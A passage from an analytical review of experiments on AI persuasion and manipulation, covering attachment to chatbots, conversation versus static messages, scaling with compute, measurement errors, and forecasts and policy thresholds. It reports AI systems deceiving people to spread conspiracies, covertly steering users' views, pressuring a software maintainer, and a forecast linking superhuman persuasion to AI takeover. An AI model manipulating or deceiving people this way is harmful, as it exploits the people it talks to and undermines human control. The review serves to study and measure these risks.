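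The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for the effect of warmth. The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and was measured with a single question. The researchers also let people say goodbye to the AI before the servers shut down, which took extra time for no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, which implies a rate of about 28% in that group. However, the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and some of those who said goodbye may just have been polite.

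Wanting to continue does not amount to addiction either. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but they based this on the direction in which each person's ratings changed, so a small change could count. They think it more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 other studies of bonds with robots and chatbots also found no proof of true attachment or behavioural addiction.

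The experiment is also one of the few tests of adaptation across sessions. Participants noticed when the AI remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. But memory had little effect on attachment. Among people whose AI remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated its memory 13 points higher than those with a cold one, so a friendly manner can apparently make an AI seem to adapt to someone when it doesn't.

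All participants used the same model, so the experiment does not show whether more capable models create stronger attachment. But Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and scores for friend-like behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored between the unadjusted Llama and the moderately warm version that people became most attached to.

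A fraudster would care less about attachment itself than about whether it makes people easier to influence. Kirk and colleagues also collected data on this. Each week, the AI discussed moral dilemmas with participants, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. They left those results for a separate paper.

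## Where the experiments agree and differ

To find out whether the conversation advantage grows with capability, researchers have to vary both the format and the model, but most experiments vary only one. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models, none of which held a conversation. Argyle and colleagues compared messages with conversations, but only for GPT-4. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro beat a baseline without generative AI but was not significantly better at manipulation than earlier models.

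| Study | Static comparison | Target | Models | Outcome | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, single messages | All texts static | People | 24, from 70 million to an assumed 300 billion parameters | Agreement, 0–100 | Scaling |
| Anthropic, Claude generations | All texts static | People | 5 | Rating, 1–7 | Scaling |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | 200-word message, for two models | People | 19, over four orders of magnitude of compute | Agreement, 0–100 | Both, but scaling mostly in conversation |
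| Chen and colleagues | Human campaign video | People | 7, in two waves | Support, yes or no | Scaling |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | People | GPT-4 | Attitudes | Interactivity |
| Costello and colleagues | One tailored message | People | GPT-5.2 | Belief, 0–100 | Interactivity |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Prewritten cards | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Odds of changing belief or acting | Interactivity, loosely |
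| Google | Baseline without generative AI | People | Gemini 3 Pro and predecessors | Manipulative efficacy | Both, loosely |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert humans | None | People | 6 | Agreement and donations | Neither |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | None | People | Several large commercial models | Signatures | Neither |
| Phishing experiments | All emails static | People | Mostly one system per study | Clicks | Neither |
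| OpenAI's games | Separate test with human judges | GPT-4o | 6 | Wins and payments | Scaling |
| *Towards Strategic Persuasion* | One round instead of three | Other models | 7 in the main test | Gain on a 1–7 scale | Both |

In nearly all the experiments on political opinion, AI shifted people's views relative to a control group, and personal data added little to the effect. The experiments agree less on the size of the advantage from conversation, with estimates ranging from about zero to 3.6 percentage points.

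The studies also differ on why conversation persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more opinions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies, and the rating for named sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging someone to ring their representative, had the strongest association. The two results may be compatible, because a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people it has already persuaded, and a rating for citing sources is not a count of claims.

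### The missing group

The next table shows which cells of the two-by-two design the main experiments covered. A study of a single model can cover at most half of them.

| Experiment | Weaker model, static | Stronger model, static | Weaker model, conversation | Stronger model, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages from 24 models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conversations with ten uniformly trained models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
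| Third 2025 experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Towards Strategic Persuasion*, model targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues lacked only one group from the full design on people, a group that received static messages written by GPT-4o. With that group, the researchers could have compared two models' conversation advantages on the same issues at the same time.

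### Which way the errors run

A measurement error distorts the conversation advantage only if it affects one format more than the other, and the trend across models only if it differs between models. Most of the known errors exaggerate the advantage of conversation for a given model, while most of those that affect the trend make progress look slower than it is.

Differences in text length can exaggerate both the advantage of conversation over static text and the growth of that advantage between model generations. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation in August 2025 and 757 in November, while participants wrote 68 words both times. (The August figure excludes GPT-4.1, whose conversations weren't saved because of a technical fault.) Comparing such conversations with a 200-word text would attribute the effect of the extra material to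 interaction. The advantage would also seem to grow between generations if newer models simply wrote more.

Payment makes people attend to things they would otherwise ignore. This raises the effect of both formats, but probably more for conversation, because a nine-minute political discussion takes more effort than reading a short text. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants talked for longer than they had to, but they had chosen to join a study in which they might talk to an AI.

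Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. A persistent chatbot makes that answer more obvious than a short text does, so this too probably exaggerates the conversation advantage. The follow-up to the contest with expert humans suggests that this doesn't explain all of AI's effect. Five to ten months later, AI was still 1.5 pp more persuasive than the human persuaders (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4), whose own effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please researchers would not last that long. This is a good argument about the effect that remained, but most of AI's effect had disappeared by then, and the follow-up can't show how much of the lost effect had been politeness rather than persuasion that participants later forgot.

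Uneven dropout probably also inflates the measured effect, because people annoyed by a chatbot may leave before giving their final answer. In Chen and colleagues' August experiment, between 1.4% and 2.0% of answers were missing in the chatbot groups, compared with 0.25% in the control group. Even if everyone who left a chatbot would have rejected its position, the true effect would be at most about 2 pp smaller. That matters little for an average effect of 20 pp on immigration, but it would be most of a 3 pp conversation advantage.

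Dropout can also flatten the trend, because if readers put off by a small model's messages leave, its score will be too high and larger models will seem to add less. In the single-message experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.5% of all participants left after being assigned to a group, compared with 2.2% of those assigned to the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent. So few people left that the effect on the results was negligible.

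Refusals lower a model's persuasion score even if the model is just as able to persuade. Kowal and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, while earlier models almost never refused. If a refusal has no persuasive effect, that rate would reduce a true effect of 10 percentage points to between 8.0 and 8.5. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds about as much as this reduction takes away, so refusals by a safer model could mask the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

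A poor choice of prompt can have an even larger effect. Chen and colleagues gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |

The standard errors are 3 to 5 pp, so it is uncertain which of the two models did better under the plain prompt. But GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information prompt in August, at 12.7 pp instead of 17.1. The information prompt may therefore have worsened the results of OpenAI's models in the contest with expert humans, which could partly explain why Claude models ranked first.

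Compute is a noisy proxy for capability, and noise in the horizontal-axis variable usually makes a fitted line too flat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of training text predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters. Effective compute multiplies the two, so it may give training text too much weight. It also leaves out improvements in training methods. A slope per tenfold increase in compute can therefore understate how much persuasion improves per year.

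Differences in post-training between models can bias the trend in either direction. Giving every model the same light training avoids this but may hide what the largest models can do.

Publication delays make the evidence out of date. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in August and another in November because new models had come out soon after the first, and their paper appeared in March 2026. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues includes studies found up to May 2025, and five of its 12 estimates come from GPT-3 models. If newer models persuade better, published results understate what current models can do. The delay does not bias comparisons between the models that were tested.

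Finally, opinion scales have a ceiling. Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move up at most 10 points. This limit affects stronger persuaders more often, so it shrinks both the conversation advantage and the trend. In the contest with expert humans, AI's lead was 8.7 pp among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 pp among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues say less room for change may explain part of the difference. Choosing issues with moderate initial support, as they did in their earlier experiments, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it for people with strong views.

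### Why the results don't fit on one curve

Even without these errors, the outcomes would have no common unit. Suppose that people's inclination to agree or act follows a bell curve, and that a persuader moves everyone by 0.4 standard deviations. The same push then produces very different results:

| Outcome | Without persuasion | With persuasion | Change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement (standard deviation 25) | 50 | 60 | 10 points | – |
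| Share who support a policy | 50% | 66% | 16 pp | 1.9 |
| Share who click a link | 5% | 11% | 6 pp | 2.3 |

Clicks show the smallest change in percentage points but the largest odds ratio. Converting between these results requires knowing the starting rates and assuming that one underlying inclination drives opinions, votes and clicks. The petition experiments count against that assumption, because the prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Scores in games such as MakeMeSay are even harder to convert, because they depend on how easily GPT-4o can be manipulated, and nobody knows what effect on a person would be equivalent to a win.

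Even within one experiment, the ranking of two models can depend on how the outcome is measured. On the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues found GPT-4.1 ahead of Grok 4 on a five-point scale (0.52 vs. 0.46 points), but Grok 4 ahead on a yes-or-no version of the same answers (12.7 vs. 11.7 percentage points). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but so are many of the gaps between successive models.

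Hölbling and colleagues tried to put different outcomes on one scale by dividing each effect by its standard deviation. This removes the units, but the studies still measured different things, including how often people complied, how much they supported a policy and how persuasive they thought a message was, which they can rate highly even if it didn't persuade them.

A shared model is a better link between experiments. Grok 4 took part in both experiments of Chen and colleagues, and on the minimum wage its effect fell from 12.7 pp in August to 10.7 pp in November. In August the chatbots argued against the increase with everyone, while in November they argued against whatever the participant believed, which could explain the drop. Measuring each developer's models against Grok 4 removes some of the difference:

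| Developer's models | Lead over Grok 4, August | Lead over Grok 4, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | +3.2 pp | +6.0 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | +1.4 pp | +2.9 pp |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0 pp | +3.8 pp |

All three leads grew, by an average of 3.0 pp. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 pp, so this is only weak evidence that the newer generation was more persuasive in conversation. The raw effects alone would not have shown this growth, because Gemini's fell slightly and Claude's rose by less than 1 pp. Neither experiment included static AI texts, so the newer models may simply have written better arguments.

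### A better experiment

A stronger test would recruit one set of targets and randomly assign each to a model, an issue and a format during the same weeks. The models would include several generations from at least two developers, and one older model would be tested again in later rounds for comparison. Beforehand, the researchers would try several prompts on a separate sample and choose the best one for each model.

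The experiment would have three formats:

1. In the live group, the model converses with the target.
2. In the transcript group, the target reads a conversation that the same model had with someone else who held a similar view on the same issue.
3. In the static group, the target reads a text by the same model with as many words and factual claims as its typical conversation.

The gap between the live and static groups measures the advantage of conversation when volume is held constant. The gap between the live and transcript groups measures how much of that advantage comes from tailored replies or from taking part in the conversation.

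To match the static texts, the researchers could use the daily correction that Hackenburg and colleagues used to keep an AI to human length, and do the same for the number of claims. They should also generate a new text for every reader. In the single-message experiment, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 pp. With only 30 texts per model, as in that experiment, this variation alone would make the change in advantage between two models uncertain by about 1.7 pp either way, however many people took part.

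The transcripts would have to come from new conversations whose participants had agreed to let others read them. Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 examples, but the UK AI Security Institute does not share the rest. The transcripts often contain personal data, and if they were labelled with their results, someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

The researchers would count refusals separately and report results with and without them. They would ask participants for their opinions right after the session. Some weeks later, they would offer participants a harmless real action, such as donating from a new bonus, in a survey that looks unrelated. They would have to wait until after that survey to explain the study's purpose.

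### How many people it needs

For two models, the quantity to measure is

change = (live − static) for the newer model − (live − static) for the older model

With n people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of σ, its standard error is 2σ/√n. The usual 80% chance of detecting a real change requires the change to be 2.8 standard errors, so detecting 1 pp requires

n = (2.8 × 2σ)²

A reasonable value for σ is 21 points, after adjusting for people's initial opinions. This estimate comes from the comparison between coached debaters and the AI held to human speed and length, which had 1,081 and 1,396 conversations and an interval of −1.7 to 1.6 pp. With this σ, n = (2.8 × 42)² ≈ 13,800 people per group, or about 55,000 in all. Adding a transcript group for each model raises the total to about 83,000. An experiment with about half as many people could narrow the interval to 1 pp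 either way, but it would miss a real 1 pp change about half the time.

| Standard deviation | Four groups, 1 pp change | Four groups, 2 pp change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 28,000 | 7,000 |
| 21 points | 55,000 | 14,000 |
| 25 points | 78,000 | 20,000 |

These are numbers of sessions, and one person can complete several on different issues. In the first three experiments of the contest with expert humans, 4,055 people completed 16,088 conversations, about four each. At that rate, 55,000 sessions would need about 14,000 people, though participants might grow more suspicious or practised with each session. If a session takes 20 minutes and pays £12 an hour, payments would total about £220,000.

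Comparing models that are further apart in compute would require fewer sessions. If the advantage grew by 1 pp for each tenfold increase in compute, it would differ by 2 pp between models a hundredfold apart, which takes a quarter as many sessions to detect as a 1 pp difference. But the weaker model must still be able to write a coherent argument, or the experiment would mainly measure when models learn to stay on topic.

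The later action is much harder to measure precisely. Donations in the contest with canvassers had a standard deviation of about 43% of the bonus, twice that of opinions, so detecting the same 1 pp change would take about four times as many people. An experiment with 55,000 people could detect a change of about 2 pp in donations if everyone returned, but in the follow-up on opinions 69% did. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months, so the second survey should probably come within a few weeks.

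## Forecasting manipulation risk from these trends

Forecasts that AI manipulation will become a serious danger usually rest on five claims: conversation persuades people more than static messages do, its effect grows as models become more capable, running the models is cheap, people will agree to talk to them, and the effects last. Not every use requires all five to be true. For example, a fraudster needs the effect to last only until the money arrives, while a government trying to sway a foreign election needs many people to talk to its chatbot and stay persuaded until they vote.

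The claim about conversation is the best supported of the five. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an advantage of about 3 percentage points for conversation over a 200-word message, though most of GPT-4o's advantage had probably disappeared a month later.

### Extending the line

In the same experiments, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 pp to the effect of a conversation. The AI models in the contest with expert humans had an effect of 12.9 pp. Extrapolating from there gives about 14.5 pp for models with ten times the compute and 16.1 pp for models with a hundred times. Doubling the effect would take about a hundred million times as much compute (12.9 / 1.59 ≈ 8 tenfold increases). If the trend holds, scale alone will make models more persuasive only slowly.

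This extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the models tested, but gains already seemed to shrink among the largest uniformly trained models. It also assumes that compute predicts well how persuasive commercial models are, but the slope was much flatter, and not clearly above zero, among models that developers had post-trained themselves. The line is based on paid British adults discussing policy for nine minutes, so using it to forecast fraud or emotional manipulation assumes that those skills improve at the same rate.

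Forecasting for a particular year from the line also requires a guess about how fast compute will grow. If developers quadrupled compute every year, it would grow tenfold in about 20 months, and the line would rise by roughly 1 percentage point a year. But GPT-4o gained 3.5 percentage points in seven months, apparently from post-training alone.

Comparisons with campaign advertising also suggest faster progress. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. In their 2026 experiments, seven newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. However, the newer chatbots typically wrote more than twice as much per conversation as the older ones, which wrote 258 or 281 words. The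 2025 prompts had also asked for simple language, active listening and rapport, so some of the progress may come from different instructions.

### What could break the line

Post-training has already moved models off the trend line and could move them further. The strongest method tested so far only chose among replies a model had already written. A company that sells products through a chatbot could instead train the model itself on millions of records of who bought something.

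Access to tools could also affect manipulation risk. A chatbot in an experiment has one text window, while an agent with internet access can look up its target, write from several accounts and try again the next day. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in 2026 in which an agent tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept its code.

Memory and long relationships could add more than scale does, if the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each adds 12.9 pp, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, roughly the one-month rate in the 2025 experiments. The effect just after each conversation would climb towards

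12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 pp

This is 8.6 pp more than a single conversation achieves. On the trend line, compute would have to increase by more than five orders of magnitude to produce the same gain. The calculation overstates the gain from repeated conversations, because by the tenth conversation on one issue the AI would have few new facts left to offer.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation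 shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the stealth effect would extend up to about 0.09 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so the true effect could be zero or perhaps three times the estimate. The chatbot could also use only the openings that users gave it, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The result is good evidence that a general-purpose assistant can't easily slip politics into everyday use, but weaker evidence about an AI companion that raises the subject itself with someone who depends on it.

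The trend could also level off. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer thinks human persuadability is closer to its ceiling than to its floor, because people have studied persuasion for thousands of years.

Safeguards can also reduce the danger while the underlying ability grows. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. But a propagandist can leave out that instruction and choose a model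 that doesn't refuse, so these safeguards mainly constrain people who use the most cautious products.

### How many people will talk

All the effects on the line apply to people who have already agreed to a conversation. For a campaign that has to find its own audience, a simple model is

average shift = share of contacted people who converse × average effect on those who do

Multiplying by the number of people contacted gives the total shift.

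The *Science* feature reported that only 73 of about 8,000 people took up an offer of a dollar to talk politics with a chatbot. The figure comes from the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, who ran an advertisement that 8,253 people saw on Meta's platforms. It led to 102 conversations in which the person wrote at least one statement, and in 73 of those the person wrote at least two. Counting only those 73, 0.88% of the people who saw the advertisement conversed with the chatbot.

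The next table combines that share with the effects from the contest with expert humans, which were 12.9 pp immediately and 1.9 pp five to ten months later. In the rows with more compute, the immediate effect is 1.59 pp larger, and the later effect is assumed to be the same proportion of it.

| Scenario | Share who converse | Effect on them | Average shift, immediately | Average shift, months later |
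|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.88% | 12.9 pp | 0.11 pp | 0.017 pp |
| Ten times the compute | 0.88% | 14.5 pp | 0.13 pp | 0.019 pp |
| Twice the engagement | 1.77% | 12.9 pp | 0.23 pp | 0.034 pp |
| Both | 1.77% | 14.5 pp | 0.26 pp | 0.038 pp |

Increasing compute tenfold raises the average shift by 12%, while doubling engagement raises it by 100%. A better advertisement could plausibly double engagement in a week.

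These figures are average shifts in agreement. If a campaign contacted a million people, about 8,800 would converse and move by an average of 12.9 points, or 0.11 pp averaged across the million. That doesn't mean 1,100 people would change sides, because only some of those who moved would cross from opposition to support.

The model probably overstates the effect on people who converse. It counts people who wrote two statements in response to an advertisement the same as paid participants who typically talked for 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues noticed that participants from a paid survey panel engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

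The assumed share of people who converse could be too low, however, because hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. The owner of a popular chatbot wouldn't need to advertise to get people to converse with it. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the stealth effect that Kalla measured is 0.85 points on a 0 to 100 scale, averaged over everyone who had the chatbot. That is more than seven times the 0.11 points in the first row of the table.

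Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That conclusion is fair for the effect on each person. But if the estimate is right, a company that controlled a widely used chatbot could still shift average opinion more than a campaign that had to recruit its audience, even without a more capable model.

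The average shift in opinion hardly matters for fraud. A fraudster who contacted a million people at the same response rate would have about 8,800 conversations. If 1% of those conversations led someone to send money, there would be 88 victims, even though the average opinion of the million would not have moved.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot and by video advertisement. For the chatbot, they assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, about the effect that remained five weeks after their first experiment, and divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05.

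| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The journal version puts the top of the chatbot range at $75, the figure Simon gives. Running the model costs about 5 cents per conversation, or 2% of the total cost when the advertisement offers a dollar. Because the rest pays for people's attention, cheaper models would barely change the total.

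The chatbots' apparent cost advantage over video advertisements depends on treating the two differently. Chen and colleagues assumed that conversations work as well in the real world as in their experiment, but that video advertisements work only 1% as well. They had asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect an advertisement would keep, and 1% was the lowest answer. With the median answer, 14%, video advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effectiveness.

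A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is also one more person who supports a policy, which need not change how anyone votes.

The supply of willing people is a tighter limit than money. Chen and colleagues estimate that reaching every American on the survey panel would persuade 5,500 people. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 and, at the prices they paid, cost around $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. But the campaign could not expect ten times the spending to persuade ten times as many people, because it would already have reached half the country's adults.

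### Three forecasts from the same evidence

In 2026, writers who accepted much the same laboratory results drew different conclusions about the future. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders soon. By "superhuman", Linch means something like an AI that is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, not one that can hypnotise people. Linch considers this ability central to many of the most likely ways AI could take control from humans.

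Linch places the persuasive ability of mid-2026 models between that of professionals and the best humans in laboratory tests, but only between that of ordinary people and professionals elsewhere. Linch also notes that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work, whereas software engineers adopted it very quickly. After new evidence in November that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. This doesn't necessarily mean that superhuman persuasion will come later than previously expected.

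Tadepalli finds no sign of powerful AI persuasion outside studies. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republican groups did about 90% of the spending, but Republicans lost badly, and polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had caused a late swing to Republicans, polls would have overestimated the Democrats instead. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of targeted voters replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

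For foreign influence operations, Tadepalli relies on older evidence from OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli explains the gap between experiments and real campaigns by saying that persuasion is easier in experiments, where participants have volunteered their attention and trust the AI by default.

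Simon also considers attention the main obstacle. On this view, persuasive messages have become very easy to produce, but getting someone to listen is hard and changing a settled view is harder. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, likewise told AIhub that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. Tadepalli counts only the direct communication of information and opinions, while Linch also counts capturing attention. The obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe could shrink as models improve if getting attention is a skill that AI can learn, but it will remain if attention depends mainly on things a model can't change, such as how many messages people already receive.

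The experiments on scale can't show whether more capable models are better at drawing people into conversation, because they begin after people have agreed to talk. One could test this by having several generations of models write the first message to comparable groups of people, then measuring how many reply and how long they continue.

### What missing evidence can show

If AI had moved millions of voters by ten points each, elections and polls would probably show it. Smaller effects could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a campaign texted every voter in a district, 1.7% replied, and everyone who replied moved by the full 12.9 points. The average shift across the district would be 0.22 points, less than a tenth of the four-point polling error. The midterm results are therefore compatible with AI that is as persuasive as the experiments suggest but reaches few people.

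The advertising figures are even less informative about conversation, since an AI-generated video is still a static message. The Republicans' defeat also doesn't show that their advertisements had no effect, because they might have lost by more without them. The reports on influence operations cover only operations that OpenAI detected, which may be clumsier than those it missed. Successful fraud would not appear in any of these sources.

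Tadepalli's evidence counts against the view that strong laboratory results quickly lead to political power. A campaign or government with a decisive tool would have every reason to use it, and the attempts so far look unimpressive. This record is weaker evidence about later models, or about AI that people already trust.

Campaigns could produce better evidence by randomly choosing which voters receive AI texts and comparing turnout between the groups. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, and American records show who voted. But if 1.7% of recipients reply and the conversation raises their turnout by 5 percentage points, the difference in turnout between the groups is only 0.085 points, and detecting it would take about 5.4 million voters per group.

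Randomising after the first reply would be far more efficient. Everyone would receive the same opening text, and those who replied would get either an AI agent or a fixed series of messages. Detecting a 5-point difference in turnout between the two groups would take about 1,600 people per group, which would require sending around 185,000 opening texts. This design would also measure the conversation advantage on real behaviour, at least among people who reply.

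### How forecasts enter policy

Google has the most direct threshold. Its policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, includes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. King describes it as covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

King gives no effect size at which a model would reach the level. Choosing one would be hard because the severity of harm depends on how many people use the model and what is at stake for them. The same 10-percentage-point effect would matter far more in a chatbot with a billion users than in a research model. King says Google is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

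OpenAI used to rate models for persuasion and gave o1 a "medium" rating, the highest its rules then allowed for release. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating because it rested mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were, which is a poor guide to whether messages change minds. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced such ratings with usage rules and misuse investigations. These could catch a campaign already under way, but they set no level of persuasive ability that would delay a release.

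The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. Its definition mentions interactions over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect, which is close to what Kalla tested. Signing is voluntary, and developers define their own risk levels.

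The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research and sets no thresholds. It cites the experiment on single messages from 24 models and the cost estimates of Chen and colleagues. It came out in February 2026, before the contest with expert humans and Kalla's field experiment. Policymakers who rely on it therefore lack the strongest evidence of what AI can do in a conversation and the best evidence that it may have little effect in everyday use.
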